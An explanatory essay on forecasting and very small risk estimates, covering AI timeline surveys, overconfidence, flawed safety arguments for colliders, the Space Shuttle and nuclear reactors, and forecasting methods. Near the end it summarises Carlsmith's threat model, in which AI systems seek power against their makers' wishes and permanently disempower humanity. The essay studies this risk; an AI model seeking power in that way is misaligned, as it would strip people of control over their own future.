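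The time employers would need to adopt the machines should not explain the gap, because respondents to both versions were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. Some may have overlooked the instruction. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they suggest other possible causes. Only people who answered the question about tasks were told to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Those who answered the question about occupations had first thought about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs, which may have made full automation feel further away.

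A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents named the year by which they saw a given probability, such as 50%, that machines would do every task. The other half gave the probability that this would happen by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34. Grace and colleagues do not know which is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The published date of 2047 depends partly on that choice of weights.

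News coverage leaves out most of this. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis that merges the two kinds of answer, found that the dates for tasks had received far more coverage than the later dates for occupations. Someone who read only the headlines would think AI researchers expected rapid change, even though half of the evidence pointed to the next century.

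This inconsistency is not the same as overconfidence. Different researchers answered each version of the question, so perhaps no individual held contradictory views, and their combined forecasts allow for a lot of uncertainty. In 2023 the researchers gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Anyone who quoted 2042 as the experts' date, with a margin of only a few years, would be overconfident.

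The sample is another reason for caution. Portfolio reports that about 10% of the 19,874 invitations brought a response, which left 1,580 researchers after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey drew its names from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

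The same survey asked for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18.3%. The average across three versions of this question was almost the same, 18.2%, so wording may matter less here than it does for questions about dates. The answers could still be wrong even if they agree across versions, and according to the survey paper, even experts may be inaccurate about a risk without precedent.

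### Why people are too sure

One common explanation for narrow ranges is anchoring. People start from a best guess and move outwards to set the limits, but they stop too soon. Someone asked for the length of the Nile might guess 5,000 kilometres, add and subtract 500, and feel that this covers most of the possibilities. The true length is more than 6,600 kilometres.

People also look for reasons why they are right, and making them consider other outcomes may not help. *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2019) found that giving a probability to every possible outcome usually made people more overconfident in their predictions about sports games and other people's preferences. Hu and Simmons had expected it to reduce overconfidence, as earlier research suggested. Spelling out the possibilities seemed to strengthen what people already believed, so risk assessors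 who use this method may become more confident without having learned anything.

In science, anchoring and the search for confirmation can reinforce each other. A physicist will look hard for a fault in the apparatus if a result differs from the accepted value, but has less reason to look if it agrees, and may stop and publish. Several laboratories can then agree because each stopped checking when its result matched the accepted value. Historians of physics call this the bandwagon effect, and cite the measurements of the speed of light from 1935 to 1941 as an example.

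Audiences may encourage overprecision too. An adviser who says a technology will arrive "between 2030 and 2080" is more likely to be right than one who says "in 2035", but the second answer sounds more expert. Issues in Science and Technology notes that experts themselves can see a statement of uncertainty as misplaced imprecision. Tetlock found that the experts best known to the media made worse forecasts. Journalists may prefer confident people, or fame may make people confident, and his data do not clearly separate these explanations.

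### How much of it is real?

Some psychologists think that their field has exaggerated overconfidence by asking misleading questions. For example, Rome is further north than New York, but most people asked which is further north will probably say New York, because it has colder winters. A quiz full of such questions will make sensible people look overconfident, even though their rule, that colder cities lie further north, works well for most pairs of cities.

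Regression to the mean, the tendency of uncertain estimates to fall closer to the average than the truth does, can produce a similar illusion. Suppose students expect scores of 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is easy and everyone scores 9. One student has a fairly good sense of how she did, so she gives that impression three-quarters of the weight and her earlier expectation one quarter, and estimates her score at 8. She knows less about the others, so she weights the two equally and estimates their average at 7. She has underestimated her own score but still believes she did better than average. If the quiz is hard and everyone scores 1, the same method gives 2 for herself and 3 for the others, so she overestimates her score but believes she did worse than average.

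In both cases the student is combining imperfect information in a reasonable way, not being vain. Moore and Healy use this kind of model to explain why the research had produced contradictory results. Studies of overestimation had mostly used hard questions, on which people overestimate themselves, while the best-known studies of people ranking themselves too high had used easy activities such as driving.

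Underconfidence is also common under some conditions. People underestimate their scores on easy tests and rate themselves below average at juggling and riding a unicycle. In one experiment, participants put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz about the native plants of the Amazon at only 6% on average, when the true average must have been close to 50%.

These objections are much weaker against overprecision. A hard question should lead people to give a wider range, and regression to the mean changes their best guess without requiring them to be too sure of it. Moore and Healy report that some ways of asking reduce overprecision but do not reverse it. The objection about trick questions also does not apply to estimates of the speed of light.

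Another kind of underconfidence is overestimating small risks. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people overestimated their chances of getting cancer, dying in the coming year and being injured in a terrorist attack. Someone unsure how small a probability is will tend to give a middling number, and if the true probability is 0.1%, nearly every wrong answer is too high.

The tendency to overestimate small probabilities raises estimates of a catastrophe, while overprecision, or too much certainty in one's own judgment, can lower them. A forecaster who knows little about a technology may say 1% when the evidence supports 0.1%. A specialist with a favourite theory of why it is safe may say 0.001%, without allowing for the chance that the theory is wrong. Knowing that experts are usually overconfident does not tell a policymaker whether to raise or lower a particular estimate, but it is a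 reason to plan for a wider range of possibilities than the expert gives.

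## Why are very small risk estimates so often unreliable?

When scientists put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they have usually calculated it from an argument about how the world works. But even careful scientists make mistakes in such arguments far more often than one time in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows that for very small risks, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the calculated number.

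Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. The scientists have estimated P(X|A), the probability of disaster if their argument is sound. People deciding whether to go ahead need P(X), the probability of disaster whether or not it is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so P(X) is the sum of two parts:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument convincing and gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. The reader also thinks that a disaster would be unlikely even then, and puts that chance at one in 1,000 too. The total is

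P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed. The total would stay at about one in a million if a refined calculation gave one in a trillion, or if someone argued that the disaster was impossible, because that calculation or argument could also be wrong. The same doubts would hardly change a larger estimate, lowering 10% to 9.99%.

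Nobody knows how often safety arguments contain serious flaws, but retractions of scientific papers give a rough indication. Ord and colleagues cite a study in which journals had retracted about one in 16,000 papers in a large biomedical database. By the study's estimate, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious flaws are probably more common than retractions, since many never lead to one. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, and people may check a report on a possible catastrophe with unusual care. But in the example above, the chance of a flaw would have to be as low as one in a million to add no more risk than the report had calculated.

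### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. A theory is general background knowledge, such as the law of gravity. A model applies the theory to a particular case, for example by choosing which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculation then turns the model into a number. The argument is sound only if the theory (T) and model (M) are adequate and the calculation (C) is correct:

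P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

If each factor is 99%, the argument has a 97% chance of being sound.

Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. When hospital staff give a drug, they get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Programmers took nine years to notice a bug in a standard Java search routine because it appeared only with very large lists. Software for estimating catastrophic risks could contain similar bugs, since it has to handle extreme conditions that programmers seldom test.

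The Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of a model error. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the relevant physics, but had left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were leading physicists who knew the work was dangerous, so even experts can rely on a flawed model when the stakes are high.

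Errors of theory are the hardest to find, because checking the arithmetic doesn't reveal them. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age. Nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within.

### The safety of particle colliders

Particle colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that these collisions could destroy the Earth, and physicists have written several arguments that they will not.

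Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), near New York, might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert all the ordinary matter it touched. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. In 1999 one team used this reasoning to calculate a risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

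In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The argument had treated the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, although observers can exist only where their own planet has survived. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, the upper limit on the risk fell to below one in a trillion a year. The case shows, as Ord and colleagues argue, that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

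#### Black holes

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN runs near Geneva, changed more often. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, follows it from the late 1990s:

| Year | Development |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Physicists say that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole |
| 2001 | Two teams show that the LHC could make them, under certain assumptions |
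| 2003 | A CERN group concludes that any black holes would quickly evaporate |
| 2004 | A pioneer of the theory of evaporation questions it |
| 2008 | Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano publish a new argument for CERN that does not depend on evaporation alone |

The 2008 argument has three layers. The first is that black holes would evaporate. The second is that if they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. The third is that if they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter, or similar ones would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

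Layers like these can greatly reduce the chance that the whole argument fails. If two arguments each have a one in 100 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. But the layers of the LHC argument are not fully independent, because they all use current physics and the same two people wrote them. The five members of the group that assessed the LHC's safety for CERN, including Mangano, also worked in CERN's theory division.

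Johnson thinks the changing arguments could be a sign that physicists had decided on the conclusion in advance. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on one of the reports, called the reviews a "foregone conclusion", but because he thought the cosmic-ray argument answered each new scare. This is plausible, since that argument is simple and does not depend on the theory of evaporation. But the fast-moving debris from a cosmic-ray collision may escape a planet that would capture slower debris from a collider, so physicists still needed the longer arguments about stars.

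CERN avoided giving a probability of disaster. According to Johnson, CERN's chief scientist said that officials were told to describe the risk as zero, not as very small. Mangano mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, but this was the chance that a certain star would have survived if the LHC's black holes were dangerous. If the astrophysics is right, the star's survival is strong evidence that the LHC is safe. But the figure does not measure the risk of the LHC, because the chance of a mistake in the astrophysics is far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

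The LHC has since run for years without destroying anything, but a quiet record like this can hardly test the formula.

### The Space Shuttle

Spacecraft have failed often enough to provide a better test of small risk estimates. Before the Challenger accident of 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly one in 100. Feynman points out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

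NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in about 68. The chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million if the managers' risk estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' had been.

The managers could have noticed the problem without knowing anything about the faults that destroyed the two shuttles. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or one in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of one in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

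Suppose a manager had allowed a 10% chance that this reasoning was wrong, and had used the figure of one in 50 in that case. The formula gives

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.002,

or one in 500. A modest doubt would have raised the managers' estimate by a factor of 200.

NASA's analysis of erosion in the booster rockets' O-rings contained a clear model error. One ring had eroded by a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared the ring to a beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through. Such a bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Officials also predicted the erosion with an equation they had obtained by fitting a curve to scattered data, and some of the measurements were twice what the curve predicted.

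Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied just as widely. NASA's management put the chance of failure at one in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at one in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at one in 300, and an independent consultant at one or two in 100. The engines caused neither of the two shuttle losses. This is weak evidence against the consultant's estimate, but 135 flights provide little evidence for choosing between one in 300 and one in 100,000.

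#### Looking back at the early flights

NASA later concluded that the early flights had been much more dangerous than even the engineers thought. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk at each stage. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, dropped after the two accidents exposed their causes, and ended at almost a tenth of its original level. collectSPACE, a space news site, gives NASA's estimates as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. A later paper based on Hamlin's work puts the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12.

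If these figures are right, NASA was lucky. At the risks that collectSPACE gives, the shuttle had only a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss. But a first loss on the 25th flight is about as likely at these risks as at the engineers' one in 100, because a lower risk makes 24 safe flights more likely and a loss on the next one less likely. The timing of the first loss therefore doesn't favor either estimate, and the case for the higher one depends on NASA's model. Analysts who know what destroyed Challenger and Columbia may also overestimate how likely those failures were beforehand.

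The later paper, *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), estimates the risk NASA could have calculated before Challenger with a probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the ways a system could fail and add up their probabilities. The estimate leaves out what engineers learned from the two accidents. The real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. If the real risk was one in 10, the assessment would have given about one in 50, which is too low but far better than one in 100,000.

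Analysts' risk assessments disagreed widely. One put the risk at one in 35, and another put it between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. According to Cross and Vesely in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, such assessments are often too optimistic about new rockets, partly because analysts usually model a mature vehicle, after engineers have found and fixed many of the early faults. In the data that Benjamin and colleagues examined, the risk typically took about 40 flights to halve.

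Calculations can also be far too pessimistic. During the Apollo programme, NASA commissioned a study of the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, the study put that chance at less than 5%. NASA then succeeded in six of its seven attempts. The study made the agency more distrustful of numerical risk assessment, which is partly why it didn't calculate the shuttle's risk carefully.

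### Nuclear reactors

The nuclear industry took up these calculations in the 1970s. Meltdowns were too rare for engineers to estimate their probability by counting them, so they used two kinds of diagram to combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts that fail more often.

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one of those systems to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the reactor's core melts if both emergency pumps then fail. If each pump fails one time in 100 when needed, and the failures are unrelated, both fail one time in 10,000. The risk of a meltdown from a broken pipe is then one in 10 million a year.

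The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the failures are unrelated. If the same maintenance mistake disables both pumps once in 1,000 times, they fail together about 11 times as often, and the risk rises to about one in 900,000. Testing each pump separately would not reveal the error. An analyst can also leave a branch out of the tree.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full assessment of this kind. It estimated that the core of an American commercial reactor would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the basic method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor core partly melted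 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

#### Does the accident record contradict the study?

Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents in which cores melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two occurred within about 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the predicted rate, but this figure exaggerates the early risk because the count ends soon after an accident.

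Three accidents are too few to measure the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one per 24,000 reactor-years to one per 1,700, so it just includes the study's estimate. The rate also depends on whether we count accidents or reactors. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors gives five meltdowns, or one per 3,000 reactor-years. However, a single tsunami disabled all three, so they are not independent evidence.

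The study examined American reactors, while Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. By 2014, American reactors had operated for roughly 4,000 reactor-years, with one core melt. If the study's estimate was right, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was 18%, so the American record does not contradict it.

Benjamin and colleagues offer another defence, arguing that only Fukushima resulted from a danger that analysts had fully considered. Poor control-room instruments made the Three Mile Island accident much worse, and operators at Chernobyl took dangerous actions that existing assessments did not cover. Known dangers therefore caused one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction.

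This is a reasonable defence of the study's arithmetic, but not of its use as an estimate of total risk. People who live near a reactor are exposed to the dangers analysts missed as well as those they listed. The record suggests that the study's estimate was probably several times too low, a much smaller error than the shuttle managers made.

### How the question changes the answer

Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. The organizers of the XPT, the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, they showed people from the same sample examples of probabilities, then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to one in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. For extinction from any cause, the median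 fell from 5% to one in 15 million.

The organizers had changed two things at once, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the format. People asked for a percentage may think mainly of whole numbers between 1 and 99. But the examples in the follow-up survey may also have led people to think of tiny numbers. They included a one in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a one in 10 million chance that a newborn will become US president. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing the same examples to two groups and asking one for percentages and the other for odds.

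Neither answer can be taken as the public's real estimate. Someone who thinks extinction is "possible but very unlikely" may have no number in mind, and may write 1% on one form and one in 10 million on another. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about plans for further research, describes a related problem in which people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it.

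Experts who have thought about a risk before are probably less easily swayed by how a question is asked, but they are not immune. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that AI researchers gave similar answers to three versions of a question about extinction, with medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. But the versions differed in details such as the time frame, so the results don't show whether researchers would give much lower answers if asked for odds.

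Readers can misunderstand odds too. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may think a one in 700 chance is larger than a one in 500 chance because 700 is the larger number. It recommends using the same denominator for risks that people need to compare, and giving a probability in more than one format. A forecaster could answer in both percentages and odds, and reconsider the estimate if the two don't match.

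### Is the extra risk just a guess?

The formula for model error itself requires a small probability, P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. One objection is that nobody knows this number, so a critic could make any activity look dangerous by choosing a high one. The table shows how much the overall risk depends on this number when a report's risk estimate is one in a billion and its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed.

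| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The objection is correct that the formula cannot produce a reliable total from unreliable inputs, but the formula does show what someone must believe to accept the report's estimate. In this example, they must be confident that the chance of disaster would be around one in a million or lower even if the argument failed, and they need evidence for that from outside the argument.

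Ord and colleagues apply this test to the LHC. Suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and that the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They say that a figure that low needs an argument to support it, though they do not claim that the actual chance is higher.

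Another mistake is to treat the chance that a safety assessment is flawed as the chance of disaster. Johnson suggests that a one in 10 or one in 100 chance of error in the LHC's safety assessment largely sets the upper limit on its risk. Using that limit as an estimate would assume that the LHC is certain to destroy the Earth if the assessment is wrong, and Johnson agrees that a mistake would not necessarily make it dangerous. His one in 10 figure also comes from a study of errors in published statistics. Most of those errors were rounding or copying mistakes that need not affect a paper's conclusion.

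Some critics worry that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that holding it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed similarly joked that the LHC had a minuscule chance of producing dragons that might eat us. Johnson replies that critics of the LHC had a specific danger in mind, which physicists had described in published research. This seems the right distinction, although people will disagree about when a danger is specific enough to take seriously.

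Some tiny probabilities are reliable, which is consistent with the formula. Lottery organizers can rely on probabilities below one in a million because they designed the draw to be simple and can check it against many past results. Estimates of the risk from a collider or a new virus cannot be checked this way.

Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the original estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that the real figure is one in a million still raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original.

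Accident records can sometimes replace the guess. For the shuttle, the failure rate of earlier rockets was a reasonable estimate of the risk if the managers' reasoning was wrong. Benjamin and colleagues instead suggest multiplying the calculated risk to correct it. In the machines they studied, dangers that analysts had missed or underrated often carried four or five times as much risk as the known ones. If the known dangers of a new system add up to a risk of one in 1,000, and the others carry four times as much, the total is one in 200.

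The two corrections give very different answers for tiny risks. Multiplying one in a billion by five gives one in 200 million, but the formula in the earlier example gave one in a million. Benjamin and colleagues studied machines that fail often enough to leave a record, so their multiplier may not apply to much smaller risks.

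## Which kinds of argument lead forecasters astray?

How much to doubt a forecast depends partly on the kind of argument behind it. Extrapolations fail when trends stop, comparisons mislead when they use the wrong cases, and a long chain of steps can turn a slight bias into a huge one. Each weakness calls for a different check.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) sorts predictions about AI by the method used to make them. The table adapts that list and adds what each method needs to work.

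| Method | How it produces a forecast | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Works out the result from known causes, as physicists do with momentum and energy | A good understanding of the causes |
| Trend | Extends past growth without explaining it | A reason for the growth to continue |
| Outside view | Assumes the new case will behave like a group of past ones | Past cases that are similar in the ways that matter |
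| Philosophical argument | Reasons from general principles about what is possible | Principles that apply to real machines |
| Authority | Relies on someone's judgment | A person who has had the chance to learn from feedback |

Many forecasts combine several methods. The futurist Ray Kurzweil treats biological evolution, technology and computing as examples of one pattern, then builds a causal model on that pattern and adds data on the steady improvement of computer chips. Armstrong and Sotala say the main evidence for the result is Kurzweil's own expertise. Someone who rejects the idea that all three follow one pattern has little reason to accept his predicted dates, however good the chip data are.

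Analysts usually check a causal model by changing its inputs to see whether the conclusion still holds. This can't reveal a cause that the model leaves out, such as the lithium reactions in the Castle Bravo bomb. Causal models are still the best choice when people understand the causes well, because they can show how the result would change in different circumstances.

### Principles and authorities

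In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that machines could never match human minds. He relied on a theorem by Kurt Gödel, which implies that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic has a true statement it cannot prove. Lucas thought humans can see that such statements are true. Armstrong and Sotala reply that he assumed a real computer program would behave like a perfect logician. People hold inconsistent beliefs and still reason well enough, and a program might do the same.

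Forecasters can restate a philosophical claim as something an observer could check. J. R. Lucas's conclusion that Gödel's theorem rules out a mechanical mind then becomes the weaker prediction that programmers will have to deal with problems of self-reference. Similarly, a proof that no intelligence can beat the average in every conceivable situation still allows for a machine that beats people in every situation people will ever face. Philosophical arguments are more useful for finding obstacles than for proving that nobody can overcome them.

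Authority is a poor guide on subjects where experts get no feedback, and no guide when large groups of experts disagree. For forecasts by non-experts, Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that the same words came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett. If the forecast then seems less convincing, the reader was relying on the forecaster's name. The same test shows how much an expert's forecast depends on reputation to persuade. Such reliance can be reasonable if the expert has a good record on similar questions, since experts may know more than they can explain.

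### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala had a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for AI that could match human thinking. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, usually the middle of a range or the year by which the forecaster saw a 50% chance. The dates often differed by 50 years.

Forecasters most often predicted that AI would arrive in about 15 to 25 years. Of the 62 predictions labelled as coming from experts, 21 (34%) put its arrival 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the work seem important but too far away to embarrass anyone during their career. The data did not support a rival theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

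Armstrong and Sotala's widely repeated conclusion that experts' predictions can't be told apart from non-experts' rests on a mistake, which they have acknowledged. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet recorded whether a prediction was based on "expert authority", but not whether the person making it was an expert. "Expert authority" meant that experts had given their intuition without further reasons, or that other people had relied on experts. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and Kurzweil and at least four others appeared in both groups.

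Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. "AGI researchers" in the table are people working specifically on AGI.

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

After the correction, the cluster still appears in every group except "others", although the band here is wider than the original one and the numbers are small. The wide disagreement also remains. The groups now look different, so the claim that experts and non-experts gave the same answers no longer holds. This difference doesn't show which group was more accurate. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose a career in it, so AGI researchers may have been optimistic before they became experts.

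Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions already known to have failed had the same pattern of waiting times as the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a prediction can have failed only if its date has passed, so failed predictions tend to have short waits. The cluster also doesn't prove that recent forecasts are wrong. Someone who predicted in 2012 that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years was predicting a date between 2028 and 2037. A better check is to ask forecasters what they would have said ten years earlier. If they would have said "in 20 years" then and still say it now, they should be able to explain what went more slowly than they expected.

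### Trends without a reason to continue

For many of the 95 dates, the forecaster used the growth of computing power to estimate when computers would perform as many operations per second as a human brain, and expected AI to arrive then. Armstrong and Sotala object that this works only if AI needs no new ideas. They distinguish insight from grind, which is progress that comes from a lot of work and money. Video games often come out late, but their makers can roughly predict the date because the work is mostly grind. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 19th-century problem, because the proof depends on an idea nobody has had.

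Armstrong and Sotala test a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. Moore's Law seems to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson's model, which predicts another economic revolution from the timing of past ones such as the industrial revolution, does worse. Anyone who believes that the industrial revolution depended on Protestantism, and that Protestantism depended on the accident of Martin Luther's career, must give up one of those beliefs or the model. The test does not refute the model, but it shows what someone must believe about history to accept it.

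Small errors in a growth rate also compound. A quantity that doubles every year grows about 1,000-fold in a decade, but one that doubles every 18 months grows about 100-fold. Even so, trend extrapolation beat individual forecasters in the XPT. Anyone who expects a trend to break should be able to say what will break it.

### Which past cases count?

An outside view can go wrong at the first step, when the forecaster chooses a reference class. Kurzweil noticed that hard drives, networks and chips had all improved exponentially, put AI in the same class and concluded that AI would also improve exponentially. But it is not obvious that intelligence is a single quantity that engineers can measure, as storage capacity is.

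A common argument for worrying about AI uses a different reference class. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than humans might control our fate. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) calls this argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can influence how AI is built.

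Carlsmith also gives an outside-view reason to doubt his own conclusion. His argument describes one very specific way the future could go, and he suspects that visions "of this type" generally turn out to be wrong, though he admits that he cannot say exactly what the type is. The risk seems near zero if an AI catastrophe is classed with past prophecies of doom, which have all failed, but large if it is classed with the arrival of more capable species, which has often gone badly for others.

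Forecasters can test how much a forecast depends on the choice of reference class by writing down several defensible classes before looking up their base rates. The choice hardly matters if the rates are close, but if they range from 0.1% to 30%, the forecast mostly reflects the choice of class, and the forecaster should report the whole range. Rejecting every imperfect class is also dangerous, as NASA officials showed when they dismissed the record of earlier rockets.

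### Detailed stories

Every detail added to a story makes it less likely to be true, but it can make the story easier to believe. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Some people may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, in which case their answer was reasonable.

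The same rule applies to forecasts. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* gives the example of an American vice-president who might become the next president. That outcome is at least as likely as the president being removed from office and the vice-president taking over, because the vice-president might also win an election.

A forecaster might give a 2% chance to an engineered pandemic by 2040, but 3% to a story in which a dismissed technician steals a virus, releases it at an airport and starts such a pandemic. The story can't be more likely, because it is only one way the pandemic could happen. This mistake is visible only when the forecaster gives both numbers, and most written scenarios prompt readers to estimate only the second. Scenarios are still useful for showing how a harm could happen and where someone could prevent it, but forecasters shouldn't judge them more likely because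 they are vivid.

### Chains of steps

The usual remedy for a persuasive story is to break it into steps. The forecaster estimates the chance of each step, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

The formula is correct but very sensitive to its inputs. Ten steps with a 60% chance each give an overall probability of 0.6%, while ten at 80% give 11%. Few people can reliably tell a 60% chance from an 80% chance for something that has never happened, but here that difference changes the answer by a factor of 18.

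Carlsmith uses six steps to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build powerful AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
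| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

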